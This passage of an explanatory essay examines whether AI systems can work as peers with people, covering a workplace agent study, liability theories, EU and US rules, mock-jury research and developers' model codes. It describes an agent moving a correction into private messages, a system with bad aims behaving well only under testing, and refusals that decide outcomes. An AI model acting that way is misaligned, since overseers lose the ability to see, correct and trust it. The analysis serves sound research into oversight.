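An administrator in each team decided which shared files Team Agent could use, but whoever came across a mistake it had made usually had to correct it. One participant compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". The same person once told the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the participant could not tell where it had recorded the instruction. The shared software also made the agent's edits hard to trace, undo or tell apart from people's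 edits.

Teams could stop the agent by removing it from a chat, withdrawing its access to files, or marking a message so that the agent would not read it. Private messages were supposed to require consent, but one participant did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them.

In one team, an engineering lead told the agent in a shared channel to "stop talking". The agent replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer to get such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared the reply with the group. The public instruction was better for oversight, however, because everyone could see that the lead had given it and notice if the agent disobeyed.

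People decided for themselves what rank the agent had, and they disagreed. Some called it a "failing apprentice" or a "talkative intern" and objected to taking direction from it. Others wanted it to challenge them. One manager thought an agent could be useful if it called out a manager's bad behaviour when no colleague would. Some firms already place agents on their organisation charts. Doing so here might show whom the agent reports to, but it would not settle which of nine colleagues can overrule it.

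Several participants thought the agent should earn its independence. One team treated it as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where people could correct it. The researchers similarly recommend that a team first limit what an agent can start on its own, then relax the limits as it proves reliable. They did not test this, and their interviews suggest it could be difficult, because the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others. Its success at finding bugs was weak evidence that it should be allowed to message a vice-president. A team would need to grant each power separately and keep checking the agent afterwards.

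### Mistakes that nobody reports

The interviews show what can go wrong with an agent in a team, but not how often. The researchers deliberately recruited people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the balance of complaints and praise among the 17 interviewees does not show how users in general view it. Eleven interviewees were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but the interviewers worked independently and gave the developers only findings and anonymised quotations.

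The two large experiments used random assignment and hundreds of participants, so their estimates of output and quality are much more reliable than anyone's recollection. But they recorded the finished work, not the errors that people missed. Ju and Aral's platform logs every message, edit and scroll, so if researchers planted errors there, they could see whether people dealt with them. In a group, they could also record whether someone who spotted an error told a colleague, and whether the colleague acted on it.

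Researchers could use Team Agent's records, which cover more than 41,000 turns of conversation, to measure how common the bystander effect was. They could compare how often people answered a request for help when the agent had replied first and when it had not. The comparison would need to allow for easy questions that needed only one answer.

Another limit of interviews is that people can describe only the mistakes they noticed. The developers remembered the agent's false comments because they were plainly wrong and wasted their morning. If the agent had filed a mistaken bug report that everyone believed, nobody would have mentioned it in an interview.

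## Laws, liability and developers' rules on who has the last word

A team can correct an office agent's mistaken bug report on its own, but if a mistake made jointly by people and an AI system harms a patient or customer, a court or regulator may have to decide who is responsible. It can't be the AI system, because it isn't a legal person that can be sued, and it has no money for damages and no licence to lose. A regulator can withdraw a faulty system and a hospital can switch it off, but the people and companies behind it bear the loss.

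Legislatures could let people sue an AI system by making it a legal person, as the law already does with companies, which can own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the EU never created that status. An AI system with legal personality could still pay only from money or insurance that somebody else had provided.

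### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. People can fairly be blamed for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, the person to blame is usually the manufacturer or the operator. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that nobody wrote, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the operator can't control it.

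In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

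Suppose a radiologist and an AI reader both clear a mammogram that contains a faint cancer. If the radiologist looked carefully, the manufacturer tested the system properly and the hospital followed its guidelines, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and the case looks like a responsibility gap. If instead the hospital halved the reading time because it had the AI system, and the patient's lawyers sued only the radiologist, the case looks like a moral crumple zone. The images and verdicts could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator would have to find out how much time and information the radiologist had, and who decided that.

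The two ideas are compatible, because Matthias asks who deserves to answer for an error and Elish asks who ends up doing so. When nobody clearly deserves the blame, the person whose name is on the file is easy to blame. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, traces part of the problem to "authority confusion", which starts when an organisation divides up the work without making clear who decides what.

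Aviation and the Linux kernel project both name one accountable person in advance. In aviation it is the pilot in command, and in the kernel project it is the contributor who signs the patch. This formally settles who is responsible, but that person can be blamed for a mistake they lacked the time or information to catch. Under an EU product liability directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anybody was careless. This compensates the victim but may leave unclear who should have noticed the error.

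### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
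- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover the knowledge and power that oversight needs, but neither mentions time. A reviewer could have everything the articles list, including training and a stop button, and still have to check 500 decisions in an hour. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

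Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force by late July 2026, moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* traces this exemption to the original Act. A hospital that buys an AI reader in 2027 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

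Many of the peers described so far fall outside the article. A coding agent or a meeting assistant is not normally a high-risk system, though it could become one if an employer used it to evaluate staff. Aircraft systems come under separate aviation law.

### The US exemption for clinical software

American law reaches oversight indirectly, through the question of which software counts as a medical device. Makers of devices have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in many cases need its clearance or approval before they can sell. A 2016 statute exempts software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

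1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, written reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

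An AI system that reads mammograms fails the first criterion and remains a device. Software that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and laboratory results can be exempt if a clinician reviews and finalises the list. The software fails the third criterion if its maker intends it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement.

The FDA considers time pressure, unlike Article 14. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases when time is short. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine information can be exempt from device rules, while one that predicts an event within 24 hours cannot. But the FDA has still not defined "time critical", as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision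 support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out, so developers have to guess which decisions count.

The fourth criterion concerns the software maker's intent rather than clinicians' behavior, so a program that describes its data and methods in plain language can qualify even if busy doctors never read the description. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users.

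The criterion also doesn't cover whether the software judged without relying on the doctor, only whether the doctor can judge without relying on the software. A physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues could have found the medical grounds for each of the AI system's diagnoses sound without realising that the system had copied some of those diagnoses from the physician's own answer.

### Whether the law allows a peer

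Neither text mentions peers, but both affect who can have the final say.

| Arrangement | Article 14, if the system is high-risk | US exemption |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests diagnoses from symptoms and the doctor decides | Allowed | Available if the doctor can review the basis |
| AI reads a scan and a human panel settles disagreements | Allowed if the panel can overrule the AI | Not available, because the AI analyses an image |
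| AI's decision stands and no person can reverse it | Not allowed | Not available, because the AI replaces the clinician's judgement |

Article 14 doesn't rule out AI systems working as peers, because it doesn't require everyone who works with an AI system to be able to overrule it. If a hospital that uses double reading makes the arbitrators the overseers, the AI system can be the first reader's peer while people keep the last word. A panel of one teacher and two AI systems, each with a binding vote, would be much harder to reconcile with the article unless a person could set the result aside.

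The US exemption leaves less room for AI systems to work as peers, since exempt software can only advise users who rely mainly on their own judgement. This doesn't prohibit peers, because a developer who wants an AI system to have more authority can still seek the FDA's permission to sell it as a device.

### Mock juries and the radiologist who disagreed

A doctor who has the legal right to overrule an AI system may still be afraid to do so. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how the public would judge such a doctor. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

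The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions:

- The account did not mention AI.
- An AI system also missed the abnormality.
- An AI system also missed it, and participants learned how often the system's "clear" results are wrong.
- An AI system flagged the abnormality.
- An AI system flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags are false alarms.

AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells such systems, reports that 72.9% of the participants sided against the radiologist when the AI system had flagged the abnormality. This was a higher share than when the account did not mention AI. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that when the AI system had also missed the abnormality, participants were no more lenient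 than they were without AI. An AI second reader could therefore hurt a radiologist's case in a lawsuit over a missed abnormality if it had disagreed with the radiologist, and its agreement did not help. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI had caught could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

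Such verdicts give radiologists a reason to defer to the AI. Recalling a healthy woman causes worry and extra tests but seldom leads to a large lawsuit, while dismissing a correct flag leaves a record that the patient's lawyers can use. If the arbitrators in the London screening study had protected themselves by upholding all 2,400 of the AI recalls they dismissed, the share of women recalled would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, and nearly all the extra recalls would have been false alarms.

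Participants were less severe when they knew the error rates. In the London study, about 88% of the AI system's recalls were for women in whom doctors found no cancer over roughly the next three years. Without that figure, jurors might assume that a flag usually means cancer and that dismissing one is reckless.

Bernstein and colleagues later tested whether the order of work matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the design, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. For one group, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI system's flag. For the other, the radiologist read the scan alone and then again with the AI result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often after the double read, even though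 this radiologist had missed the bleeding twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce radiology practices' liability.

The double read also meets the first condition of a peer arrangement, since the radiologist forms a judgement before seeing the AI system's. The legal incentive to use a double read encourages independent judgement, whereas the incentive to accept every flag discourages it. But a procedure that jurors approve of doesn't necessarily catch more bleeds.

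These experiments measured the opinions of people reading short accounts, not whether radiologists changed their decisions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. The participants also judged only the radiologist, so the results don't show how they would have divided blame between the radiologist and the hospital or developer. Jurors may be unwilling to shift accountability onto an "AI employee", even if managers do so in a survey.

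### What developers write about their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle disagreements with people. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave, and the version of 29 October 2026 has a new section on human oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares this version with the previous one. A model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, because its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident. It must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. If it disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise the concern through a legitimate channel where one exists. These rules are at the Spec's highest level, so no instruction in a conversation can cancel them.

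The Spec treats everyday disagreements similarly. In one example, a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than refuse or place the order at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead.

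According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. A model therefore doesn't always have to defer to the user. For example, a company could build a code-review program in which the model works as the programmer's peer but under the company's authority. If the model objected to a change, the change would go to a second engineer, and the programmer who wrote it couldn't order the model to withdraw the objection.

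Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. The code aims to keep people in meaningful control and will guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in a Reuters interview carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that the draft requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The draft describes the company's intentions rather than the behavior of its current models, because Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

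Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to describing an AI as a peer. It calls Claude's general role "AI collaborator" but adds that the term isn't ideal, because it can imply more shared ownership of the work than Claude generally has. Claude should point out when a plan looks mistaken and then respect the decision of the people it works for. It may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not deceive those people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown.

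Refusing a task has more effect than objecting to it, because the work stops unless somebody else does it. If a company depends on one AI system for a task that its employees can no longer do, the system's refusal could decide the outcome in practice, even though the system has no formal authority.

A published rule is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

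### The safety argument against equal authority

The case for keeping the last word with people is that no one can verify much about an AI system's aims. If a person and an AI system have equal authority, some decisions will follow the system's judgment over the objections of the people responsible. That is acceptable only if the system has aims those people would endorse. Greater ability doesn't make up for bad aims, because it lets the system win more arguments and do more damage.

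A good record doesn't prove that a system has good aims, because one with bad aims might behave well while people are testing it. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. OpenAI's reason is that tests measure safety properly only if a model behaves the same way in training, testing and ordinary use. But a system with bad aims could appear to follow this instruction during tests too.

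A simple calculation shows why a small doubt can matter. Let q be the probability that the system's aims are bad, B the benefit of giving it equal authority if they are good, and L the loss if they are bad. Equal authority is worthwhile only if:

(1 − q)B > qL

If q is 1%, the loss must be less than 99 times the benefit. An agent that can change a company's code, accounts and security settings could easily do more damage than that, and some of it might be permanent. An AI system that only reads mammograms could do less damage, because each decision concerns one woman and staff can track its recall rate. So the argument is much stronger against some systems than others. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate q, which is another reason for caution when the possible loss is large.

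Human control has drawbacks too. Anthropic's constitution concedes that Claude would have to accept correction even when resisting would have been right, and argues that this is worth it while people are so poor at verifying an AI system's motives. The London arbitrators' dismissal of correct early warnings illustrates such a drawback.

### Objecting without deciding

Defenders of peer arrangements can accept all of this, because a right to object is different from a right to decide. In the Aberdeen screening service, the AI system could only object, yet its objections led senior readers to find extra cancers. If its aims or its threshold had been wrong, the readers would have wasted time on bad objections, but every recall would still have needed a person's approval. Article 14 and all three developers' documents are compatible with this kind of peer.

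Separating the two rights works only if people can reject an objection in practice. An AI system that argues faster than anyone can check may determine the outcome without having a vote. A radiologist who expects a jury to side with the system may uphold a flag that looks wrong, which gives the system authority that no hospital or legislature decided to give it. A hospital could reduce that pressure by recording the radiologist's reasons for dismissing a flag and the system's false-alarm rate at the time, so that a jury would hear both.
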